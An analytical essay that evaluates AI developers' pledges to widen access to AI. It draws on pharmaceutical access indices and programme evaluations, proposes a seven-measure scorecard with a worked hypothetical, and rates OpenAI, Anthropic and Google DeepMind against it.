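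The share of patients a company reaches also depends on the denominator. For several indicators, the foundation counts patients as eligible only if a health professional has diagnosed them or identified them as suitable for the product. With hepatitis C, doctors had treated only 20% of the people infected but about 56% of those diagnosed. A company could report the higher figure without mentioning that most infected people don't know they are infected.

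### The November 2026 edition

The latest Access to Medicine Index, published on 10 November, shows that drug companies now have access plans for 69% of their late-stage products, more than triple the share in 2018. Six companies, up from five in 2024, run what the Access to Medicine Foundation calls inclusive business models, which serve people on very low incomes while covering their own costs. Together, the six operate in all 113 countries the Index covers. Novartis ranked first for the second time, closely followed by GSK.

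Most companies said they were reaching more patients, but few broke down their numbers in enough detail for the foundation to judge the impact. Adding the figures together would not help, because the industry has no agreed way to count patients, as PharmaVoice noted in its coverage of an earlier report. For example, one company might count the treatments it ships while another counts the people who take them.

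The 69% figure needs similar care because it measures plans rather than patients. The Access to Medicine Foundation found that the plans vary considerably in scope, and companies have tended to neglect the poorest countries. In the 2024 edition, access strategies covered 85% of products in upper-middle-income countries, 76% in lower-middle-income countries and only 39% in low-income countries.

### Whether the Index changes companies' behaviour

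The most thorough critics of the Index are Milsom, Dumont-Leblond and McCoy (2024), in *Corporate accountability in global health governance*, a study for the United Nations University. They object that most of the data come from a survey that the companies fill in themselves, and that nobody can replicate the ranking because the foundation doesn't publish the data behind the scores. The foundation's checks partly answer the first objection. Researchers can check public registries to see whether a company has registered a drug or holds a patent, but usually only the company knows how many patients it has reached.

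Milsom and colleagues also think the standards are too low. In the 2022 edition, a company could earn full marks for licensing by issuing one licence, and points for an access plan that covered one country. They complained that the foundation adjusted indicators on which companies did badly but kept those on which nearly all did well. The 2026 changes partly address this complaint by removing three indicators that most companies had satisfied.

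*Addendum to Corporate accountability in global health governance* (Milsom and McCoy, 2025) found that the new patient-reach indicators rewarded companies for disclosing their numbers rather than improving them. The 2026 criteria do include "tangible progress" towards a target, but the company sets the target, so it can choose an easy one.

The most serious objection to the Access to Medicine Index is that nobody has evaluated whether it improves access to medicines. Campaigns and threats of regulation put pressure on the same companies in the same years, so they could also explain any improvement. GSK came first in every edition from 2008 to 2022, which suggests that the ranking mostly recorded differences that already existed. McCoy and Milsom (2025), in *Corporate accountability*, argue that the Index may even do harm, because companies advertise their rank and can use their reputation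 to resist regulation. They advise global health organisations to stop endorsing it.

The foundation declined Milsom and colleagues' invitation to comment on their analysis. In a review of the Index's 20 years, it argues that comparing companies in public has raised expectations and served as "a catalyst for change" (Access to Medicine Foundation). It also quotes a Sanofi executive, who said that the Index had shown the company to be less successful in low-income countries and had helped it adjust its strategy. This example is specific, but Sanofi has an interest in good relations with its assessor. The foundation's chief executive said in 2024 that it had expected more progress, according to Devex's *Some progress, but Big Pharma not moving fast enough to deliver access*.

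The rise in access plans since 2018 is consistent with both the foundation's account and the critics'. A better test would compare the 20 companies with somewhat smaller drug companies that the foundation has never ranked. If the smaller companies adopted access plans just as quickly, the ranking probably did not cause the rise.

### What a sound evaluation needs

Companies' own programmes have the same problem. Lexchin's figure that 94% of evaluations were of low or very low quality comes from *Industry-Led Access-To-Medicines Initiatives In Low- And Middle-Income Countries* (2017), by Peter Rockers and four colleagues at Boston University. Lexchin applies it to 53 price-reduction schemes, but the study's finding is different and worse.

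Rockers and colleagues found 120 access programmes run by 21 companies, 57 of which used donations and 53 price cuts. Companies claimed that 70 of the programmes had made an impact, according to Boston University School of Public Health's *More Rigorous Evidence Needed on Pharma Access Programs* (2017). Only seven of the 120 programmes had a published evaluation, and these seven had produced 47 articles. About 29 of the articles were of low quality and 15 of very low quality, together 94% of the total. Three were of moderate quality and none was of high quality.

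Most of the evaluations lacked a baseline, which is a measurement taken before the programme starts, and a comparison group of similar people or places without the programme, which shows what would have happened anyway. Researchers need both to estimate additionality. Richard Laing, one of the study's co-authors, told The Lancet Global Health Blog (2017) that companies had almost always commissioned evaluations after the event, when it was too late to collect a baseline.

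Novartis arranged a proper evaluation of its Novartis Access programme in Kenya, which offered 15 medicines for conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and breast cancer at a wholesale price of $1 per treatment per month. The company brought in Boston researchers at the start and gave them control of the evaluation and the right to publish whatever they found. In *Effect of Novartis Access on availability and price of non-communicable disease medicines*, Rockers, Laing and colleagues randomly assigned eight Kenyan counties to receive the programme or serve as the comparison group. They then surveyed clinics and patients' homes as well as the company's customers.

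After 15 months, clinics in the counties with the programme were more likely to stock two of its 15 medicines, one for high blood pressure and one for diabetes. The programme had no clear effect on the availability of the 15 medicines as a whole, on their price, or on whether patients had medicine at home, though with only eight counties, the trial could have missed a modest effect. Novartis had hoped to reach 20 million patients a year by 2020, but a count of treatments sold would not have shown any of these results.

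An AI developer could use the same method when it cuts a price or opens free accounts for clinics:

additional users = change in programme districts − change in comparison districts

Suppose a developer halves its price in some districts, and the number of people using its service there rises from 20 to 60 per thousand adults. In similar districts where the price stays the same, it rises from 20 to 45. The cut therefore added 15 users per thousand, not 40. Some of the 15 may have switched from a rival's chatbot. If the number of adults using any AI service rose by 30 per thousand with the price cut and by 25 without it, the cut added only 5 AI users per thousand.

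Researchers should also record who the new users are. Laing warned that low-priced products often benefit middle-income groups who know how to get them, rather than the poorest. *Evaluation of pharmaceutical industry-led access programmes* (Wirtz, Rockers and colleagues, 2019) divides programmes into 11 strategies and gives each a logic model, which traces the steps from what a company does to what patients gain. AI developers could adapt this template.

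### A scorecard for AI developers

Trials are too slow and expensive to cover every product in every country, so outsiders also need a few measures that they can update each year. The seven below would show whether people had a fair chance to use AI, but not whether it had made anyone healthier or better taught.

| Measure | Formula | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Release lag | Date a model becomes available in the country − date it first became available anywhere, in months | 3 months or less |
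| Price burden | Monthly price of a fixed amount of use ÷ median monthly income | 2% or less |
| Active users | People who used the service on at least four days in the month ÷ adults × 1,000 | The gap with rich countries narrows each year |
| Capability gap | Average test score of users in rich countries − average score of users in the country | 10 points or less |
| Language gap | A model's test score in English − its score in the local language | 10 points or less |
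| Share of proceeds transferred | (Money given + free service at marginal cost) to low- and middle-income countries ÷ revenue | 1% or more |
| Explained exclusions | Adults excluded with a published reason ÷ all adults excluded | 100% |

Two of the pass marks, the three-month cap on release lag and the United Nations' 2% target for internet prices, have a basis outside the scorecard. The others are judgements. Critics and developers can dispute them but should settle them before anyone sees the results.

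The price formula uses the median income, which half the population earns less than, because a few rich people can pull up the average. The capability test gives the same few hundred practical tasks to the model behind each plan, in one language, and weights the results by the number of users on each plan:

average score = sum of (share of users on a plan × score of that plan)

With 400 tasks, chance alone can move a score by up to about five points, so a pass mark much stricter than 10 would mean little.

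A hypothetical developer, X, has $10 billion in annual revenue. It serves a rich country with 40 million adults, a middle-income country with 100 million and a poor country with 60 million.

| Measure | Rich country | Middle-income country | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag for the newest model | 0 months | 2 months | 12 months so far, not yet launched |
| Price ÷ median monthly income | $8 ÷ $2,000 = 0.4% | $5 ÷ $250 = 2% | $4 ÷ $60 = 6.7% |
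| Active users per thousand adults, with last year's figure | 400 (350) | 150 (90) | 20 (10) |
| Average test score, and gap | 78 | 72, gap 6 | 51, gap 27 |
| Language gap | 0 | 7 | 37 |

Each country's average test score depends on which plans its users have. In the rich country, 60% of users are on a free plan that scores 70 and 40% are on a paid plan that scores 90, so the average is 78. In the middle-income country, 90% are on the same free plan and the rest are on the paid one, so the average is 72. The poor country has only older models, with 95% of users on a free plan that scores 50 and the rest on a paid plan that scores 70, so the average is 51.

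To measure the language gap, testers use X's newest free model, which scores 70 in English and 63 in the language of the middle-income country. In the poor country, 40 million adults speak a language in which the model scores 49, and 20 million speak one in which X has published no test. The scorecard counts an untested language as zero, which gives X a reason to test it. The poor country's gap, weighted by number of speakers, is (40 × 21 + 20 × 70) / 60, or about 37 points.

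X says that it gave away $500 million, or 5% of its revenue. Of this, $400 million is the retail value of 2 million free one-year accounts in the middle-income country, which cost X $1 a month each to serve, or $24 million in all. The other $100 million is cash, but $40 million of it went to universities in the rich country. X's real transfer was the $24 million plus the remaining $60 million in cash, which comes to $84 million, or 0.84% of its revenue. Discounts on paid plans don't count as long as the price covers X's costs, because X earns money on those users.

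X also shuts out a fourth country, with 20 million adults, because of an embargo. X has published the legal reason and applied for a licence. It has given no reason for withholding its newest model from the 60 million adults in the poor country, so it has explained 20 million of its 80 million exclusions, or 25%.

### How a developer could game the scorecard

X could report a flattering version of every figure without telling a lie.

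| Measure | What X could announce | How it would get there | Figure for the two poorer countries together, or for X as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | "Poorer countries wait two months" | Leave out the country with no launch | 5.75 months |
| Price burden | "Plans from $1 a month", or 1.7% of income in the poor country | Sell a plan with five questions a day | 2% and 6.7% |
| Active users | "Half our users live in poorer countries" | Ignore the size of the population | 101 per thousand adults, against 400 |
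| Capability gap | "The same app everywhere" | Run weaker models behind the same name | 6 and 27 points |
| Language gap | "An average gap of 11 points" | Leave out the untested language | 18 points |
| Share of proceeds | "5% of revenue" | Value free accounts at the retail price | 0.84% |
| Explained exclusions | "We explain every country we don't serve" | Count only complete exclusions | 25% |

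The easiest of these tricks is to count only the launches that happened. The Office of Health Economics' *How long are patients WAITing for new treatments?* avoids this problem for medicines by reporting the share of newly approved ones that patients can get in each European country, which ranges from 93% in Germany to 5% in Turkey. An average waiting time for the medicines that did reach Turkey would leave out the other 95%. For the same reason, the scorecard keeps adding months for a country until the model arrives there. It should count a launch only when ordinary customers can sign up and use the model at normal limits. Otherwise, X could open a waiting list and call it a launch.

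X could also divide by the number of adults who are online instead of by all adults. If a quarter of adults in the poor country are online, X has 80 active users per thousand of them, four times the figure in the scorecard. This is useful for judging X's own work, since a developer can't build mobile masts, but X should report it beside the figure for all adults, not in place of it. Growth rates would make X look better too, since use doubled in the poor country while the gap with the rich one widened.

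Gaming one measure sometimes shows up in another. If X lowers its price by offering a weaker model, the capability gap grows. If it hands out free accounts that people try once and forget, the number of active users hardly changes. X could still train its models on the test questions, or pay for a good translation of the test but not for data in the language. Testers should therefore write new questions each year with native speakers and keep them secret until after the test. Explanations of exclusions are the easiest to fake, because X can cite "security reasons" without giving details. A reason should count only if it is specific enough for outsiders to check.

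Outsiders can measure release lag, price, capability and language without relying on the developer, by buying accounts in each country and using them as customers do. The Access to Medicine Foundation, by contrast, depends on drug companies for patient numbers. Outsiders would also notice if the developer quietly switched users to a smaller model. Active users and transfers are harder to measure because the records belong to the developer, which should let an independent auditor inspect them. Whoever publishes the scorecard should take no money from developers or their investors. Milsom and colleagues point out that two funders of the Access to Medicine Index, the Wellcome Trust and Stewart Investors, have held shares in companies it ranks.

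The publisher should also avoid combining the seven measures into one number. X passes all five country measures in the middle-income country and fails all five in the poor one, which has 60 million adults. Weighted by population, its pass rate is 62.5%, which suggests good progress towards keeping the pledge and hides the failure in the poor country. A scorecard should therefore print the result for the worst-served country next to every average.

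## Applying the measures to the pledges of 2026

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish much less than the invented developer X did, so an outsider can fill in only part of the scorecard for them. No independent body seems to have tried to do so. The verdicts here rest on the companies' own statements, their list prices and press reports up to early December 2026.

A pledge is "kept" if the developer meets the pass mark across low- and middle-income countries, and "partly kept" if it does so in some of them or for some of its models. It is "not kept" if the evidence points to failure, and "impossible to tell" if the necessary figures are not public. A pledge must be testable against some mark to commit a company to anything, though a company could fairly object that it never promised to meet these ones.

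| Measure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release lag | **Partly kept.** The public got GPT-5.6 12 days after its first users, except in excluded countries | **Partly kept.** Fable 5 went straight to the public, but the 14 countries known to have joined the Mythos programme in June include none in Africa or Latin America | **Impossible to tell.** No complete record of launch dates by country |
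| Price burden | **Partly kept.** ChatGPT Go cost 1.1% of average income in Indonesia and 2.1% in India | **Not kept.** The cheapest plan cost $20 a month in early 2026, or 9% of average income in India | **Partly kept.** Google matched OpenAI's prices in both countries |
| Active users | **Impossible to tell.** OpenAI publishes growth and rankings, not levels | **Not kept.** Anthropic's own index showed no sign of poorer countries catching up | **Impossible to tell.** No figures by country |
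| Capability gap | **Impossible to tell.** No figures on which plans people use in each country | **Impossible to tell.** Same reason | **Impossible to tell.** Same reason |
| Language gap | **Partly kept.** GPT-5 did as well in Japanese as in English on one hard test, but most languages have no published score | **Not kept.** Anthropic admits that its products lag in many African languages | **Impossible to tell.** Google collects speech in India, but that doesn't show how well its models understand it |
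| Share of proceeds transferred | **Impossible to tell.** The cost of free use is secret | **Impossible to tell.** Same reason | **Impossible to tell.** Same reason |
| Explained exclusions | **Partly kept.** OpenAI explained the limited launch of GPT-5.6, but not each country it leaves out | **Partly kept.** Anthropic explained why it refuses Chinese-owned firms, but not why it omits Somalia | **Not kept.** Google lists the countries it serves and gives no reason for leaving out the others |

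No developer is rated "kept" on any measure, and ten of the 21 cells cannot be filled. Anthropic has the most failures, partly because it discloses more. Google has published neither its users by country nor a frank account of its weakest languages, so it gets no verdict on either measure. If a missing figure counted as a failure, as an untested language does on the scorecard, Google would fail six measures, Anthropic five and OpenAI three.

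### OpenAI's prices and free users

At $4.60 a month, ChatGPT Go costs no more than 2% of average income only in countries where that income is at least $2,760 a year, which excludes every low-income country. Anthropic's $20-a-month plan meets the same limit only where average income is at least $12,000 a year, close to the top of the middle-income group. Both results would be worse with median incomes, as the scorecard requires.

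OpenAI can reply that free use matters more than any paid plan. More than a billion people use its products, most of them without paying, and that may do more good than any grant. The scorecard values free use at what it costs the company and sets the target at 1% of revenue. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026), so it would have to transfer $500 million a year. If a free user costs $1 a month to serve, 42 million free users in low- and middle-income countries would be enough, and OpenAI almost certainly has them. If a free user costs 10 cents a month, it would need 417 million, and it is much less clear that it has that many.

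OpenAI would also have to subtract what it earns from showing adverts to free users. Much of this free use would exist without any pledge, since a student in Lagos who lost ChatGPT would probably switch to Gemini.

### The OpenAI Foundation's money

The nonprofit that controls OpenAI can also reach people whom the products don't by selling shares and spending the money on anything that serves the mission. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the foundation's first tax filing since the restructuring. At the end of 2025, the foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in OpenAI and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares, making it the largest charity in the United States by assets. It gave away about $41 million that year, or 0.025% of those assets.

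American tax law requires private foundations to pay out about 5% of their investment assets a year. The rule does not cover the OpenAI Foundation, which is not a private foundation, as the Times notes. If it did, the foundation would have to pay out $8.35 billion a year on its $167 billion, roughly 200 times what it gave. Congress wrote the rule to stop foundations that depend on one donor's fortune from hoarding it while enjoying a tax exemption. The same reasoning applies to the OpenAI Foundation, which depends on one company's shares.

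The 200-fold gap is still unfair to the foundation, because it began 2025 with about $14 million and received its present stake only in late October. Private foundations owe the 5% on an asset only for the part of the year they held it, and have until the end of the following year to pay. This foundation would therefore have owed about $1.5 billion for 2025, due by the end of this month. It would be behind, though not hopelessly, since by early December it had approved $1 billion of commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026).

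For 2026, a private foundation with the same assets would have to pay out the full $8.35 billion by the end of 2027. The OpenAI Foundation has announced nothing on that scale for a single year. In March its chair promised at least $1 billion, or 0.6% of its assets, over the following year (Taylor, in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). That billion includes the first spending from a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and making society resilient to AI, which had no time frame, as Newsday reported. The foundation would take three years to spend $25 billion at 5% of its assets a year, and 25 years at $1 billion a year.

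The foundation's defenders are right that a large shareholder that sells quickly pushes down the price of its remaining shares. That rules out selling the whole stake at once, but the foundation could still sell a small part each year. In October 2025, OpenAI's current and former staff sold about $6.6 billion of their shares in a single transaction. The foundation could also give shares directly to other charities. It has a reason to sell some, since nearly all its wealth depends on one company, and OpenAI's revenue did not grow between September and November.

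The OpenAI Foundation is also new. In August it described its team as "still small" and was hiring for a head of grant operations and more than 20 other roles. An organisation without a head of grant operations would probably waste much of $8 billion. This is a reasonable excuse in 2026 but will be a poor one by 2028.

### Where the foundation's grants go

Nearly all of the 2025 money stayed in the United States. The OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million for 208 community organisations across the country, out of the year's total of about $41 million. The table adds the main programmes announced since then that have a stated sum.

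| Programme | Amount | Who benefits first |
|---|---|---|
| People-First AI Fund, first round | $50 million, including the 2025 grants | Community groups in the United States |
| People-First AI Fund, 2026 | $50 million | 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C. |
| Common Health Coalition | $100 million | Patients in four American states, with more regions to follow |
| Public Data for Health | More than $125 million | Researchers anywhere, through open datasets |
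| Weather and crop-disease forecasts | $60 million | Farmers in South and South-East Asia and East Africa |

Of this $385 million, 52% is for people in the United States, 32% is for data that anyone can use, and 16%, or about $60 million, is for low- and middle-income countries. The foundation has other programmes, such as those on Alzheimer's disease and AI safety, so these shares could change. But the $60 million is only 6% of the $1 billion it has approved, and the foundation does not appear to publish a breakdown by country.

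Open data is the hardest of these to classify. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes projects to predict how drugs move through the body and to publish records of failed drug programmes. A university in Nairobi could use the results of both without asking permission. But whether a patient in Kenya gains will depend on the price of any resulting drug, which raises the same problems the drug companies have had.

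The health grant shows how favouring Americans could mean fewer people are cured. Makanju explains in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy* that the coalition will use AI to find hepatitis C patients who have dropped out of care, aiming to double cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Two-thirds of Americans with the disease are untreated, compared with about 80% of patients worldwide. Egypt spent about $130 to find and treat each patient, so at its costs $100 million would cure around 770,000 people. That overstates what the grant could achieve elsewhere, because infection was unusually common in Egypt, which made patients cheap to find. The American programme is also meant to extend to HIV prevention and some cancers, so the comparison is not like for like. Even a quarter of the Egyptian figure would still be about 190,000 people.

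The farming grant is much closer to the mission's wording. The OpenAI Foundation's *AI forecasting for smallholder farmers* sets a target of reaching 100 million farmers in three years, at 60 cents each. Most will need only a basic phone, because the forecasts arrive by text and voice message. One of the six recipients, AIM for Scale, is responsible for persuading governments and development banks to take over the cost, a step that donors of worm medicines neglected. The foundation cites randomised trials in which farmers who received timely forecasts changed what they planted and spent, and it plans further evaluations.

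Another recipient, Digital Green, runs an advice app called FarmerChat with more than 2.1 million users. It built the app on OpenAI's models, according to Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* (2026), so part of the grant may return to OpenAI as fees. The groups in the People-First fund, by contrast, can choose any company's tools, or none (OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026)). The foundation could publish how much of its money returns to OpenAI, or avoid the fees by using its contractual right to free API access.

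OpenAI itself also works abroad through the Horizon 1000 clinics programme. It and the Gates Foundation jointly committed $50 million to the programme (Lichtenberg (2026), in *Gates Foundation, OpenAI unveil $50 million 'Horizon 1000' initiative*), so OpenAI's own contribution is unknown.

Overall, OpenAI has partly kept its pledge. Its cheap plan and free tier reach much of the middle-income world, but people in low-income countries depend on a free service with no guarantee and on a foundation that has so far spent most of its money in the United States.

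### Anthropic

Anthropic promises that AI's benefits will "reach people everywhere", and it is the only one of the three that has tried to assess such a promise in a yearly report. Its *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) gives examples such as the World Health Organization's Africa office, which used Claude during an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and now writes its situation report in under an hour instead of up to a day. Such examples show that some people benefit, but not how many go without. Anthropic also wrote the assessment itself, though its Long-Term Benefit Trust added a closing commentary. OpenAI had still not published its first yearly report in September.

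Anthropic's largest gifts with a stated recipient are American. It is spending $150 million on Claude Corps, which will place 1,000 trained fellows with nonprofits "across America" (Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Corps* (2026)). Another $150 million over three years goes to the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme, and in October Anthropic gave American government bodies a 40% discount that includes the API (Anthropic's *Partnerships*). Poorer countries had no such API discount in early 2026. Anthropic also offers discounts to nonprofits, and 25,000 use them, most with fewer than ten staff (Gamboa, *Anthropic expands AI support for nonprofits as it files to sell shares* (2026)). The number of these nonprofits outside rich countries is unknown.

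Anthropic's main commitment abroad is a four-year, $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation, which also covers work in the United States. The largest part is for health in low- and middle-income countries. The Next Web's *Anthropic and the Gates Foundation are betting $200 million* called it four times the size of Horizon 1000, OpenAI's deal with the same foundation. Per year, the ratio is closer to three if Horizon 1000 runs to the end of 2028. The Gates Foundation supplies the grant money, while Anthropic supplies Claude credits and staff support (Quartz (2026)). If the partners value those credits at list price, the partnership costs Anthropic less than its share of the $200 million.

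Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to a new Public Benefit Fund, and lets the board add 2% each time the company's value rises by half above a set baseline. *Anthropic announces 'Claude Corps' to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (Gamboa, 2026) reported a $965 billion valuation in June, at which 5% is about $48 billion. If the fund spent 5% of that a year and sent half of the spending to low- and middle-income countries, they would receive $1.2 billion a year. That is nearly 3% of Anthropic's revenue at its 2026 pace, which would be enough on its own to pass the scorecard's test.

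This calculation is hypothetical for now, because stockholders had yet to approve the fund as of late October. Anthropic chose to make the fund a company it wholly owns instead of a charity, so that it could move between different kinds of giving. The fund therefore has no legal minimum payout and avoids the supervision that state attorneys general exercise over charities. Anthropic's examples of giving are large donations to nonprofits and direct payments to specific groups, and the only example it develops is workers who lose out to AI. A farmer in Burkina Faso is unlikely to benefit unless the fund's rules name people in that position.

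Gamboa also reports that critics think AI companies give in order to win goodwill from a worried public. They may be right, but a selfish motive doesn't make a clinic's software work any worse. The motive does help predict where the money will go. A company that wants goodwill from voters and officials who may regulate it will spend in the United States first, as Anthropic has.

On the evidence, Anthropic has not yet kept the access part of its promise. Use of its products remains concentrated in rich countries, it had no cheap plan in early 2026, and the $48 billion is still only planned.

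### Google DeepMind

Google pays for most of the work that would count towards DeepMind's pledge. It is funding Project Vaani, which aims to record more than 150,000 hours of speech across every district of India, to capture dialects as well as languages (Pollard, 2026, *Gates Foundation launches coalition to build more representative language data sets*). Its charitable arm, Google.org, joined the Gates Foundation and Microsoft in offering grants of up to $250,000 for AI in African languages. The organisers chose 26 projects from more than 800 applications, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane names 26 grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). Even if every project received the maximum, three of the richest donors in the world would be giving $6.5 million between them.

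Google's open models may matter more than its grants. Its weather model NeuralGCM helped to produce the monsoon forecasts that India sent to 38 million farmers. Google deserves part of the credit, since researchers blended NeuralGCM with a model from the European weather centre and with India's own rainfall records, according to the University of Chicago's *Artificial intelligence is helping Indian farmers adapt to climate change*. In September the Gates Foundation and Google announced a plan to bring AI resources to 200 million farmers, a target they have not yet met.

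The scorecard misses nearly all of this, because a farmer who gets a text message has no Google account, and neither does a Ugandan who uses a local model built on Gemma. DeepMind could reasonably argue that its pledge is about benefit and that open science delivers it. To support this, it would have to count the people who gain from its open models and estimate how many would have done as well with someone else's. Without those numbers, and without users by country, nobody outside the company can tell whether Google DeepMind is keeping its pledge.

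### The promise on languages

In September, Anthropic, Google and the OpenAI Foundation were among the 60 signatories of a pledge on language access. They pledged that within five years, an estimated 3.4 billion people whose languages AI models now serve badly "will be able to use AI tools in their own language and voice" (Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*). The pledge is more specific than any of the three developers' mission statements, since it has a number and a deadline. However, the OpenAI company, which trains the models, did not sign it.

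The text does not define "able to use", so a model that understands half of what a nurse says in Hausa could qualify. The signatories plan to build benchmarks, and a secretariat will track each one's commitments, but they will work out the structure and governance over the coming year (Gates Foundation's *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people* (2026)). They should use that year to set a minimum score for each language, such as ten points below English, and to publish today's scores as a baseline, because otherwise they will be able to declare success in 2031 regardless of the results.

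Elizabeth Kelly, who runs Anthropic's work with nonprofits, told Pollard that the company's products "lag in many African languages in particular". This is a useful disclosure, and scores for each language would make it more useful.

### Figures that would settle the doubtful cells

Each company already holds, or could easily collect, the numbers that are missing.

| Figure to publish | Measure it would settle | Who should publish it |
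|---|---|---|
| Date on which each model opened to ordinary users in each country | Release lag | All three |
| Adults in each country who used the service on at least four days in the month | Active users | OpenAI and Google |
| Share of each country's users on each plan, and the model behind each plan | Capability gap | All three |
| Scores on the same practical tasks in a hundred languages | Language gap | All three |
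| Cost of free use in low- and middle-income countries, minus advertising income there | Share of proceeds transferred | All three |
| Grants paid, by country where the work takes place, with credits valued at cost | Share of proceeds transferred | OpenAI and its foundation, Anthropic and Google |
| Reason for each country or type of firm excluded | Explained exclusions | All three |

The companies may object that rivals would exploit such figures. This objection is weak for users by country, since Anthropic already publishes an index of use for each country, apparently without harm. It is stronger for the cost of serving a free user, because a competitor could work out profit margins from it. An independent auditor could inspect that figure in private and publish only whether the transfer exceeds 1% of revenue.
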